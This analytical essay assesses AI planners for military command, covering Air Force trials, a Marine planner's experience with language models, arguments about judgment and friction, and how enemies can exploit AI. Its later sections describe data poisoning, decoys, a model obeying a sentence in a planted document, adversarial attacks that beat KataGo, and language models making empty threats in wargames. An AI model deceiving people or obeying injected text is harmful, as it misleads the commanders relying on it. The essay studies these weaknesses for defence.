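| 97% | 91% | 67% |
| 90% | 73% | 25% |
| 70% | 34% | 1% |

These numbers are illustrative. People or later tools may catch earlier mistakes, and some mistakes do little harm. But a force that wants to automate the whole chain needs either very reliable tools or good checks between them, because a tool that scores 97 percent on one step won't necessarily lead to sound orders 97 percent of the time.

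The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026. Its task, according to an official Air Force photo caption, was to build tools that recommend actions against targets and generate COAs. The service published its account in September, again without speed or accuracy figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Frost as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. She also said that Air Force and Space Force operators face the same basic difficulty of making sense of large amounts of data and setting priorities under time pressure. Her remarks support using such tools across the services but don't show whether the plans had improved since DASH-3.

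### Did anyone fight back?

None of the published accounts of these trials mentions an enemy that studied the software's plans and changed its behavior to defeat them. New taskings did keep arriving at DASH-2, and in July 2026 the rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may shoot, changed during the simulation. Such changes test whether a tool can update its plan, but not what happens when an opponent notices, for example, that the tool always sends its jammers in ahead of its fighters, and waits for them. At DASH-3 the Air Force judged whether COAs were viable and tactically valid, but its release doesn't mention playing them out against a live enemy staff.

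Ohlund seems to want harder tests. He said in the September release that the Air Force was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" toward ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". The July trial also focused on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Ambiguous problems will be harder to score because competent evaluators may disagree about which risks a plan should take.

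The Marine Corps has planned a contest against an opponent that adapts. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and defense contractors were to play online wargames against software from the company Strategy Robot from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027. The games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The official announcement describes the software as "not a scripted computer opponent" and says it will change its strategy during the game. Because people and software will play against each other, a plan that looks good on paper can still lose. However, the tournament will test a specialized program in a simulated battle, so its results may not apply to a language model that drafts plans for a staff.

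Some evidence suggests that the type of software affects how well machines plan against an opponent. In a German research project that simulated about 5,000 fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, tactics from language models usually lost to tactics from specialized AI agents, according to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026). Anyone claiming that AI can or can't plan against an opponent therefore needs to specify which kind.

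### Campaign plans at US Forces Japan

The DASH and MASH trials all dealt with tactical problems. Armed forces also use AI for larger-scale plans, but there is less evidence about how well this works. Small Wars Journal describes a November 2025 exercise at the US Army's staff college in which officers used AI to plan for a simulated joint task force under a four-star commander. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36 percent cut in strategic and operational planning time, but this is the seller's own figure and measures speed, not the quality of the plans.

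*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) gives a more useful account. Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes campaign planning there, where he used language models in his daily work. His team worked mostly on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and also experimented with other companies' models.

Denzel found that the models wrote clear and coherent plans very quickly, but he complained that these plans tended to give every objective similar weight and left the hard choices unmade. Suppose a campaign plan includes a large exercise to improve readiness and a promise to reduce aircraft noise for the towns near a base. A well-written plan can include both, but the commander still has to decide which one gives way when the exercise needs night flights. A staff that gets such a tidy plan in seconds may brief it to her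 before anyone has noticed the conflict.

The planners in Japan had a problem of this kind. Their headquarters is responsible for military readiness, managing an alliance, and carrying out policy and diplomacy, often all at once. These jobs come under different authorities and have different measures of success. When the planners used language models to define the command's roles and missions, every draft was defensible but failed in some respect, usually because it ranked one role below another. They compared the failures and concluded that no single scheme would fit. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and priorities.

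The models were useful here because they produced drafts quickly. The team could compare several, see where each failed, and learn something about the command that it might have missed by spending weeks polishing one. Denzel thinks staffs in general should work this way, showing commanders several framings with an analysis of where each fails and what the commander has to choose.

But Denzel's example doesn't fit his main complaint well. The drafts in Japan set priorities, at least by implication, by putting some roles below others, while the human planners decided not to rank the three roles. Denzel could reply that the planners did so knowingly, and that the priorities in the drafts were a side effect of how the model had organized the text. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the planners differed from the model more in awareness and authority than in planning skill.

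His account is also one planner's experience, with no measurements and no second staff doing the same work without AI. He acknowledges that staffs liked balanced, inoffensive plans long before language models, so it is hard to say how much worse the software made this habit.

Denzel goes further and argues that better data or prompts can't solve the problem, because priorities are "asserted by an authority" rather than found in the data. But a model can rank three roles and give reasons if a planner asks it to. The ranking has no force until the commander adopts it, but neither does a ranking from one of her colonels. His argument is therefore strong on who has to make the choice, but weaker on whether a model could give good advice about it.

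Denzel's account doesn't support the claim that AI struggles to propose COAs at the campaign level. The models at US Forces Japan easily proposed plausible plans, but the difficulty was in seeing each plan's tradeoffs and choosing between them. A trial that scored plans the way DASH-3 did would probably miss that difficulty, because all the rejected drafts might have been scored as viable.

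## Is command a kind of problem that machines cannot solve?

The Air Force trials gave software tidy data and no enemy that fought back. A skeptic can therefore accept every result from Las Vegas and still hold that machines cannot command in a real war. Several scholars do hold this, but "machines cannot command" can mean that no machine could do it in principle, that today's machines can't do it, or that nobody could show in advance that a machine would do it reliably, even if it would. These claims need different evidence. A better model next year might refute the claim about today's machines without refuting the claim about proof.

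### Guessing at explanations

In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that command is, in principle, a kind of problem that machines cannot solve. They reason that command decisions in war depend on abduction (reasoning from a surprising observation to its best explanation), while machine learning relies on induction (generalizing from examples), and that neither can replace the other. They conclude that AI will remain of limited use in both tactical and strategic command, even with more data and computing power.

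Suppose that at dusk eight fishing boats near the drifting ship switch off their transponders, the radio beacons that broadcast a vessel's identity and position. A staff could reason about this in three ways:

| Form of inference | What the staff starts from | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Enemy militia boats always go dark at dusk, and these are militia boats | These boats will go dark at dusk |
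| Induction | All 40 militia boats in last month's log went dark at dusk | Militia boats go dark at dusk |
| Abduction | These boats have gone dark, as militia boats would | These may be militia boats |

The deduction can't fail if its premises are true. The induction fails if the 41st militia boat leaves its transponder on. The abduction can fail even if its premises are true, because smugglers also turn off their transponders, and so do fishermen who want to hide a good spot from rivals.

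The premise that command needs abduction is right about moments like this one but less convincing for command as a whole. Working out fuel or pairing weapons with known targets takes little abduction, but Hunter and Bowen extend their conclusion to tactics. The best tool at DASH-3 wrote viable tactical plans 97 percent of the time, so either those problems needed no abduction or the software could do what abduction does in some other way.

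Abduction can be split into two steps, thinking of explanations and choosing between them. Software can do the second with ordinary probability. Suppose the staff initially thinks the boats are 70 percent likely to be fishermen, 20 percent smugglers and 10 percent militia, and that the chance of going dark at dusk is 0.1 for fishermen, 0.5 for smugglers and 0.9 for militia. Multiplying each pair of numbers gives 0.07, 0.10 and 0.09, and dividing each result by their total, 0.26, gives the new probabilities of 27 percent for fishermen, 38 percent for smugglers and 35 percent for militia. The arithmetic is simple, but it gives no weight to an explanation that nobody listed, such as the enemy paying real fishermen to go dark so that the fighters would come and look. The dispute is about whether a machine can think of such an explanation.

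A language model can produce such a list, including decoys, if an officer asks it why a fishing fleet would go dark. Hunter and Bowen could answer that the model only repeats explanations from its training text. The premise about induction is weak here. Training a language model is inductive, because it adjusts the model to fit an enormous number of examples, but how a system learned doesn't settle what it can do afterward. A child who learns long division from worked examples, for instance, can then divide numbers that weren't in them.

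Logicians would agree that the two forms of reasoning are different, because rewording one cannot turn it into the other. A program can still get the results of abduction by making many guesses and discarding those that fail a test. The blog essay *LLMs for theory-building* makes this argument about programming, where a language model can write many attempts and a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects the bad ones. The staff watching the boats has no equivalent test. It can send a fighter on a low pass to see how the crews react, but an enemy who expects the pass can tell the crews what to do. The lack of a reliable test is a better objection to machines in command than the difference between forms of logic, though it is a problem for human staffs as well.

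In their notes, Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle they identify. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues that the card game Magic: The Gathering is Turing complete, which means that players can set up a game that carries out any computation. No program can therefore work out how every possible game would end, and war is presumably no simpler. However, undecidability rules out only a method that is always right, not one that usually beats the opponent. People play Magic well without a perfect method, and generals also command without one.

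Hunter and Bowen wrote about what they call narrow AI and treated general AI as science fiction. That was a common view when their article went through review in 2022 and 2023. Two years later, they still defended their conclusion on the podcast episode *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions* (2025). Since then, it has become possible to check more directly whether programs can explain things they have never seen.

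### A test of unfamiliar worlds

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small video games that come with no explanation of the rules or even the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most five keys, a click and, in some games, an undo button. The designers avoided similarities to existing games and left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge of other games should help very little. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The score compares the number of moves a player needs with the number people need, so a program gains little by trying everything.

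People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup in September.

Scores depend heavily on the setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A setup adapted to OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model.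 Some of the low scores therefore came from poor memory rather than poor reasoning. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but a headquarters would presumably let its software keep its reasoning between requests.

How GPT-6 Astra played is more relevant to Hunter and Bowen's argument than its score. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a separate trial where the model could run its own code, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, wrote another program to model the patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. It had to work out from a few odd events what kind of world would produce them, which Hunter and Bowen say requires abduction. With its reasoning preserved, the model needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize tested members of the public it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles, but its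 human baseline included only those who finished the level.

Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff thought that even a program that solved a game would need many more moves than a person. Within six months they were wrong, so claims about what machines can't do yet should probably include a date.

The games leave out much of what makes the drifting ship a military problem. They have no enemy. The patrols in the maze follow fixed rules, which don't change when the player works them out. Nobody plants false cells in the grid, whereas a staff has to consider that a radar contact may be a decoy. Some of the games let the player undo a bad move, but a commander can't undo sinking a boat full of fishermen. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts. ARC Prize itself describes the games as deterministic and closed-ended and says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

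The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that machine learning cannot, in principle, form and test explanations. But nobody in the games was trying to deceive the model, so the results are weak evidence that a model could detect deception.

### Cheap prediction and costly judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) concede more to machines, but in *Prediction and Judgment* they use economics to argue that AI makes people more important in war. They set out the steps of this argument in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

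A decision can be divided into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, so it includes recognizing a boat in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting its course. Judgment means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. In Lindsay's (2023) example from *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a program can forecast the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you hate carrying one.

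Machine learning has made prediction easier. As people use more prediction, the good data and clear judgment that go with it become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that machines can't supply the judgment, and that war tends to involve bad data and bitter disagreements about goals. On these premises, an army that buys more AI will need more from its people.

Automation can still work if someone can make the judgment beforehand. A captain who orders the ship's guns to fire at any incoming missile has made one decision that covers every missile. If the right response depends on the details of each case, someone has to judge again each time. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine this with the quality of the data in a grid:

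| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Automation works well (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting, where an error may kill civilians or friendly troops) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

The grid fits the cases so far rather well. When the odds are reliable and the target values are agreed, assigning weapons to boats belongs with logistics. If a cloud comes over and nobody updates the table, the same task moves into the risky cell, but the officer's screen looks the same. At DASH-3 the organizers supplied the odds, so the software had plentiful data, which it might not have in a real war. The planners at US Forces Japan had plenty of text and a hard choice about which role came first, and the way they ended up working with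 the models largely matched the grid.

It is less clear that people have the advantage when the data are sparse and the judgment is hard. Goldfarb and Lindsay call it a comparative advantage, but in economics a person can have a comparative advantage in a job and still be worse at it than a machine. Suppose a program is ten times as good as an officer at scheduling supplies and twice as good at strategy. The officer still has a comparative advantage in strategy, because she is less far behind there. If the force has one program that can do one job at a time, the officer should do strategy. But the force can run a second copy of the program, which removes the economic reason for giving her the job. Goldfarb and Lindsay need to show that people are better at strategy, or give a reason unrelated to skill for people to keep it.

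The comparison of judgment to butter has a similar gap, because cheap bread raises demand for butter only until someone sells margarine. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for substitution where people can specify the judgment in advance, but language models have made the limits of that exception less clear. A model given the instruction "keep the crew alive and don't fire first" will rank outcomes in situations that the commander never specified. It can also predict her choices from her past decisions. Such a ranking has no authority until she adopts it, but it may still be good.

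The premise that war provides bad data holds up better. Lindsay takes eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell say make a task suitable for machine learning, and finds that war mostly doesn't meet them. Inputs and outputs are poorly defined, there are few comparable wars to learn from, and goals shift, so feedback is unclear. Commanders have to explain their decisions, sometimes to a court martial. The work is physical and the situation keeps changing. Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will also make war change faster and so undermine the stability that machine learning needs. He thinks war more easily meets only one condition, tolerance for error, because commanders accept that bombs often miss, though they don't accept such errors in a hostage rescue or with nuclear weapons.

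One item on Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list is out of date. It favors tasks that don't require long chains of reasoning based on common sense, but language models now handle many such chains. They can also apply general knowledge to a war that has produced little data of its own. However, they can't supply missing facts about these particular boats, and wars are still rare and differ from one another.

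Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect the job to get harder for the people who still do it, because junior officers will have to check whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, weigh its political consequences and reprogram systems that fail in the field. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, likewise argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking between people and machines instead of just speeding up the old process. But the growing importance of human judgment does not ensure that lieutenants will exercise it well.

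### Friction, chance and the weather

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought Napoleon's armies, used the word "friction" for the small mishaps, such as a lost messenger or a flooded road, that nobody can foresee and that together make performance worse than the plan assumed. It became soldiers' usual word for why plans go wrong. He also stressed that an enemy, unlike a sculptor's marble, is "an animate object that reacts".

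Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, combines these ideas with Boyd's. His premise is that war is nonlinear, meaning that effects aren't proportional to their causes and the whole can't be found by adding up the parts. For example, a tug that arrives six hours late may change nothing, or it may leave the ship drifting into hostile waters and start a war. Friction, chance and the enemy's reactions make war even less predictable. Programs that learn from past data do worst where such data are scarce, and nobody has data on how a nuclear war unfolds. Johnson argues that people can make sense of something new through what Boyd called orientation. He concludes that AI can't reliably complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them.

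War's nonlinearity is hard to deny, and it can make small errors in a forecast grow quickly. If the error in an estimate of where the boats will be doubles every hour, an error of one meter grows to about a kilometer in ten hours, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A sensor a thousand times more precise would delay an error of that size by only about ten hours. No amount of computing power removes this limit, so Johnson is right that better machines won't make war predictable. But a general faces the same limit, because it comes from the situation.

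Weather is the standard example of a nonlinear system, and computers forecast it several days ahead far better than any person can. They do this by rerunning the forecast with new measurements, much as shoot-look-shoot software replans after each shot. So nonlinearity alone is no reason to prefer a human forecaster. But an enemy, unlike a storm, can anticipate a forecast and act to make it wrong, which is the difference Clausewitz stressed. Goldfarb and Lindsay make the same point about planning, arguing that if AI gets good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem. The reacting enemy is the hardest part of Johnson's argument to answer.

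Johnson's premise about people needs the most support. He admits that human decisions in war are "far from perfect" and says only that people's psychology, culture, emotions, experience and luck give them "a sporting chance". Machines can be lucky too, so luck is a strange thing to count as a human strength. Some of the questions he thinks machines can't answer, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, concern values rather than prediction. They fall under Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about judgment and have little to do with nonlinearity.

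People have a poor record of predicting wars. In February 2022 the Russian government expected a short war in Ukraine, and so did many Western officials. Lindsay treats every war as evidence that at least one side misjudged who was likely to win, because fighting is so destructive that both sides would prefer a deal if they agreed about that. This is slightly too strong, because two governments that judge their chances correctly may still fight if neither trusts the other to keep its word. Still, people's poor record weakens the case for leaving forecasting to experienced leaders.

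Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts but not to eliminate strategic surprise, partly because the necessary data are often missing or corrupted. He also thinks governments can't rely on it for judgment. His forecast seems fair, but a program that can't eliminate surprise is still useful if it misses fewer events than the staff it advises. Testing this would require collecting forecasts from officers and programs about the same events and scoring both against what happened.

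Some defenders of Clausewitz no longer rely on the claim that people are better than machines at command. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) identifies the main problem as the possible loss of *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation at a glance, rather than whether machines can sometimes recommend better operations. Officers develop this ability by making decisions, so an officer who spends ten years approving a machine's decisions may never acquire it. This argument holds however well machines perform on tests, but it supports training officers without the software at least as much as it supports keeping an officer in every loop.

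### Testing before the war

Friction also makes it hard to show that a machine is ready. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. In Lindsay's account, Parnas objected that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but nobody could know what either looked like until the day of the battle, when the enemy could still change them. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions either, so it would have to work the first time.

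Parnas knew that most military software starts out full of errors and becomes reliable because people repair it in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. A mathematical proof of correctness wouldn't have reassured him, since it shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write the specification. His dismissal of AI hasn't lasted so well, because he was writing about programs built from hand-written rules. But his point about testing still applies to better models, because it doesn't depend on how the software works.

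No peacetime exam can show that a general will do well in the next war, either. Armies promote officers on the basis of exercises and earlier campaigns, and some of them fail when the fighting starts. But generals fail in different ways, whereas if every headquarters uses the same model, one blind spot can mislead all of them on the same day. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this danger algorithmic monoculture. A force could reduce it by using several unrelated models, or by keeping some staffs that plan without one.

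How much this should worry a commander depends on the decision. A tool that schedules tanker aircraft every day builds a track record within months, and the staff can see when it goes wrong and fix it. Planning a campaign takes weeks, which leaves some time to notice a bad assumption. But no tool can build a track record for the first hour of a war between nuclear powers. People have no track record in that situation either, so Parnas's argument doesn't show that they would do better. It does give a government a reason not to commit in advance to whatever an untested program recommends.

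## What can an enemy do to an AI planner?

Unlike a storm, an enemy can find out which air route a staff prefers and close that one. It can learn an AI planner's habits, feed the planner false inputs, or change tactics so that the planner's past data become misleading.

### False inputs and misleading data

A decoy is a fake target, such as an inflatable missile launcher. A spoofed signal is a transmission with false content, such as a transponder message that places a patrol boat 20 miles from its true position. A planted document is a forged order or map that the enemy wants the staff to capture. A language model that reads the document may even treat a sentence in it as an instruction. A good decoy is usually harder for a staff to notice than jammed communications because it looks like ordinary data.

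The enemy can also manipulate the records that software learns from, a tactic called data poisoning. When the eight fishing boats switched off their transponders at dusk, the staff put the chance that they were militia at 35 percent, partly because real fishermen went dark on only one evening in ten. Suppose the enemy had spent the previous two months paying fishermen to go dark, so that the log accurately showed them doing it on eight evenings in ten. The same calculation, still done correctly, would then give a 75 percent chance that the boats were fishermen and only a 12 percent chance that they were militia.

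Machine learning works best when new cases resemble the cases it was trained on. Engineers call it distribution shift when the new cases differ. This can happen by accident, as when a camera system trained in summer has to work in snow, but an enemy can also cause it on purpose. If every past attack began with jamming, the enemy can attack without jamming, and a warning program trained on those attacks may fail to raise an alarm. A high score on last year's data is weak evidence that the program will catch the new attack, because the enemy chose a tactic that wasn't in that data.

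### A game with two routes

A small invented game shows why habits are dangerous. A staff wants to destroy a missile battery that threatens the drifting ship, and its aircraft can take route A or route B. The defender can guard only one of them. The attack succeeds with these odds:

| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by route A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attack by route B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

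If the defender picks a route to guard by tossing a coin, the best plan is always to take A, which succeeds 55 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for B. The same would be true if a storm closed one route at random. But once the defender notices that the aircraft always take A, it keeps the guard there and their chance of success falls to 20 percent. Switching permanently to B or strictly alternating between the routes doesn't help for long, because the defender can learn either pattern and move the guard to match.

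The solution is for the planner to choose at random, with the right odds. Suppose it takes A with probability p. If the defender guards A, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p), or 0.6 − 0.4p. If the defender guards B, it succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.7p. The first expression falls as p rises and the second grows, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 4/11. Both then equal 5/11, or about 0.45. Even a defender who knows the planner's exact method can't reduce the chance of success below that. The defender does best by guarding A with probability 7/11, which limits the attacker to the same 0.45. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

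The planner uses its better route less often because the defender has more reason to guard it. Software that only ranks plans by expected success would never recommend this.

The guarantee requires giving up some success against a careless defender, since always taking A would have won 55 percent of the time against the coin. It is also an average, which offers little reassurance to a commander who attacks once. And it depends on keeping each day's choice secret. If a tanker always takes off early when the aircraft are going by B, the defender can watch the tanker and hold the attack's chance of success to 0.2 every time.

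The guarantee also depends on the table of odds being correct. If the enemy secretly moves missiles near route B, the odds there might fall from 0.6 to 0.3 even when the main guard is on A. The same random mix would then guarantee only about 0.26, while the planner's screen would still show 0.45. A decoy can do more damage. If the guard is on A but fake launchers make the planner calculate that it is on B, the planner will send everything down A at odds of 0.2, which is worse than if it had no information about the guard.

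### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

The best evidence that strong software can have such weaknesses comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversarial policy, a program meant only to beat one particular opponent, by having it repeatedly play a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from the games. The researchers could see how KataGo would respond to any position, but the attacking program had no access to KataGo's internal workings.

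The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The new attacker won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate fell only about a move before the capture.

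Amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its method from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. So a system can perform well on average, which is what most tests measure, and still have a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit at will.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trap. The original attacker almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it recovered. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of that defense and two others. In one, attacker and defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's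 type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. Newly trained attackers beat all of them:

| Defense | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

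The defenses reliably stopped attacks the program had already faced, and some new attacks succeeded less often when it searched longer. One attacker won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 steps but 4 percent when it searched 4,096. But each defense taught the program to handle known versions of the trap, not the general idea, which a person can explain to a beginner. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the research, KataGo's developer pointed out that even some attacks with new names used the same kind of ring. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests don't establish how vulnerable KataGo is today.

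An enemy would have a harder time than these researchers did, because it could not play thousands of practice wars against an unchanging copy of a classified planner. But armed forces often build on commercial models, so an enemy may be able to study a public model related to the planner. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) warns that adapting a public model to a new job changes only a small part of it, so its weak points would probably survive. The paper is mainly about image recognition, but the Go results fit its warning. People have used the ring trap to beat several other Go programs, including ones whose inner workings are secret.

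### Programs that bluff

Specialized programs now beat the best people at several games that involve secrets and bluffing. Such games might seem harder for machines than Go, in which both players can see the whole board.

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces that the opponent can't identify. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The games took three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for habits in the program's play, and he knew that it would not adapt to him. Before each move, Ataraxos generates many guesses about the hidden pieces, weighted by likelihood, and plays possible moves forward from each. It then picks its move partly at random,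 as the planner with two routes should.

The online game Generals.io is closer to a fast battle. Players move every half second, see only the area near their own territory, and can feint on one side while attacking on the other. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that played on the public site for two months without being changed. It came first in all ten weekly rankings and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Anyone could study recordings of its games. The best human still won about a quarter of the time, and losing that often would matter if a fleet were at stake.

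In poker, GTO Wizard AI approximates a Nash equilibrium after training on hundreds of millions of hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat an earlier champion program by 19.4 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands, where strong professionals typically win about 5. Every language model tested lost to GTO Wizard AI. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands, compared with 136 for GPT-4. GPT-5.3 also had a predictable habit, similar to always taking A. When it raised a bet in one common situation, it nearly always held one of the very best hands, so an alert opponent could fold.

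Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave language models detailed rules that human poker players had written for each situation, which cut their losses by 49 to 61 percent. Even with these rules, GPT-5.5 lost about 6 big blinds per hundred hands. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that a staff shouldn't assume a language model will vary its plans well just because it can explain why it should.

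Diplomacy adds negotiation, as seven players make and break alliances. In 2022 Meta introduced two programs, Cicero for the full game and Diplodocus for a version without talking. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an experienced player describes how Diplodocus got strong results from moves that people usually avoid, such as entering a neighbor's home territory early, which players tend to treat as an act of war. But winning doesn't prove that a program handles people well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) presents tools for detecting persuasion and deception in players' messages, so that researchers can judge Cicero's communication separately from its tactics. Language models do bluff in the wargame of *Age of LLM* (2026), where 28 percent of the messages that losing models sent near the end contained threats they couldn't carry out.

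These programs show that machines can cope with deception, but their success also owes a lot to fixed rules and practice. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in training, which was possible because a computer can play Stratego against itself and determine who won. The program isn't told where each enemy piece is, but the rules list all 40 pieces and what each can do. A staff watching a fishing fleet has no such list. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 real games, and it matched the game's own engine on every square at every turn. Nobody can check a simulation of a future war that way. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators.

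The Stratego and Generals.io programs have beaten excellent humans, but those wins also don't show how the programs would fare against an opponent searching for their weaknesses. People had used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited its blind spot, and it took a purpose-built program to find it. Wang and colleagues thought methods designed to approach an equilibrium, including the one used by an earlier Stratego program, might resist such attacks better. That is plausible because a good random mix of moves leaves fewer habits to exploit, but the idea needs the same kind of hostile testing that KataGo got.

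A planner could also watch the enemy for habits and exploit them. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that does this in two very small poker games while still playing soundly against an equilibrium opponent. In the game with two routes, a planner that sees the guard on B for ten days will favor A. A defender who expects this may have guarded B for those ten days to lure the planner onto A.

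### People are fooled too

An AI planner's weaknesses favor human planners only if humans are harder to predict or deceive in practice, and humans have been deceived too. In 1943 British officers planted false letters on a corpse in a Royal Marines uniform and let it reach the Spanish coast. The German command believed the letters and reinforced Greece and Sardinia, while the Allies landed in Sicily. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026) reports a more recent example. At a NATO experiment in late 2025, the company Reality Defender inserted deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings or images) into planning scenarios and found that experienced war planners were susceptible to them. The company sells deepfake detection and the article gives no error rates, but the result is not surprising.

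Human planners are predictable too. An army teaches its officers the same doctrine, and a general who tries to choose at random between two routes will often avoid the one she used yesterday, which is a pattern. A fair comparison of human and AI planners therefore has to assume that an enemy can fool both.

If people and AI planners fail in different ways, each might catch the other's errors. Some machine errors are easy for a person to see. Li and colleagues mention a poker hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair, an error that a player glancing at the table would have noticed. An amateur who knows about the ring trap can also see it forming while KataGo still rates its position as winning.

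False inputs are harder for a human reviewer to catch. Suppose software falls for one decoy in ten, and a reviewer working alone would fall for one in five. If their failures are unrelated, only 2 decoys in 100 will get past both. If the reviewer sees the same false picture and misses every decoy that the software misses, 10 in 100 will get past both, and her review will have added nothing. In the example of the poisoned log, an officer who reads it will reach the same wrong conclusion as the program. She needs a separate source, such as a harbor official who knows that someone has been paying the fishermen.

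A reviewer can also reject good plans because they look strange. Many experienced Diplomacy players would have vetoed Diplodocus's early move into a neighbor's territory. So differences between human and machine errors are useful only if the reviewer can tell the planner's blind spot from a good idea she hasn't seen before. A force could help reviewers do this by training software to attack its planner, as the Go researchers did, and showing them the traps it finds.

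### One model in many headquarters

Suppose 20 headquarters each have a 5 percent chance of falling for a certain deception. If they use unrelated methods, one will fall for it on average, and the chance that all 20 will is practically zero. If they all use the same model with the same data, the average is still one, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 fail together. An evaluation that reports only the average error rate would give the same result for both forces. The difference matters to an enemy, because a trick that works once against the shared model is worth saving until it can be used against all the headquarters at the same time.

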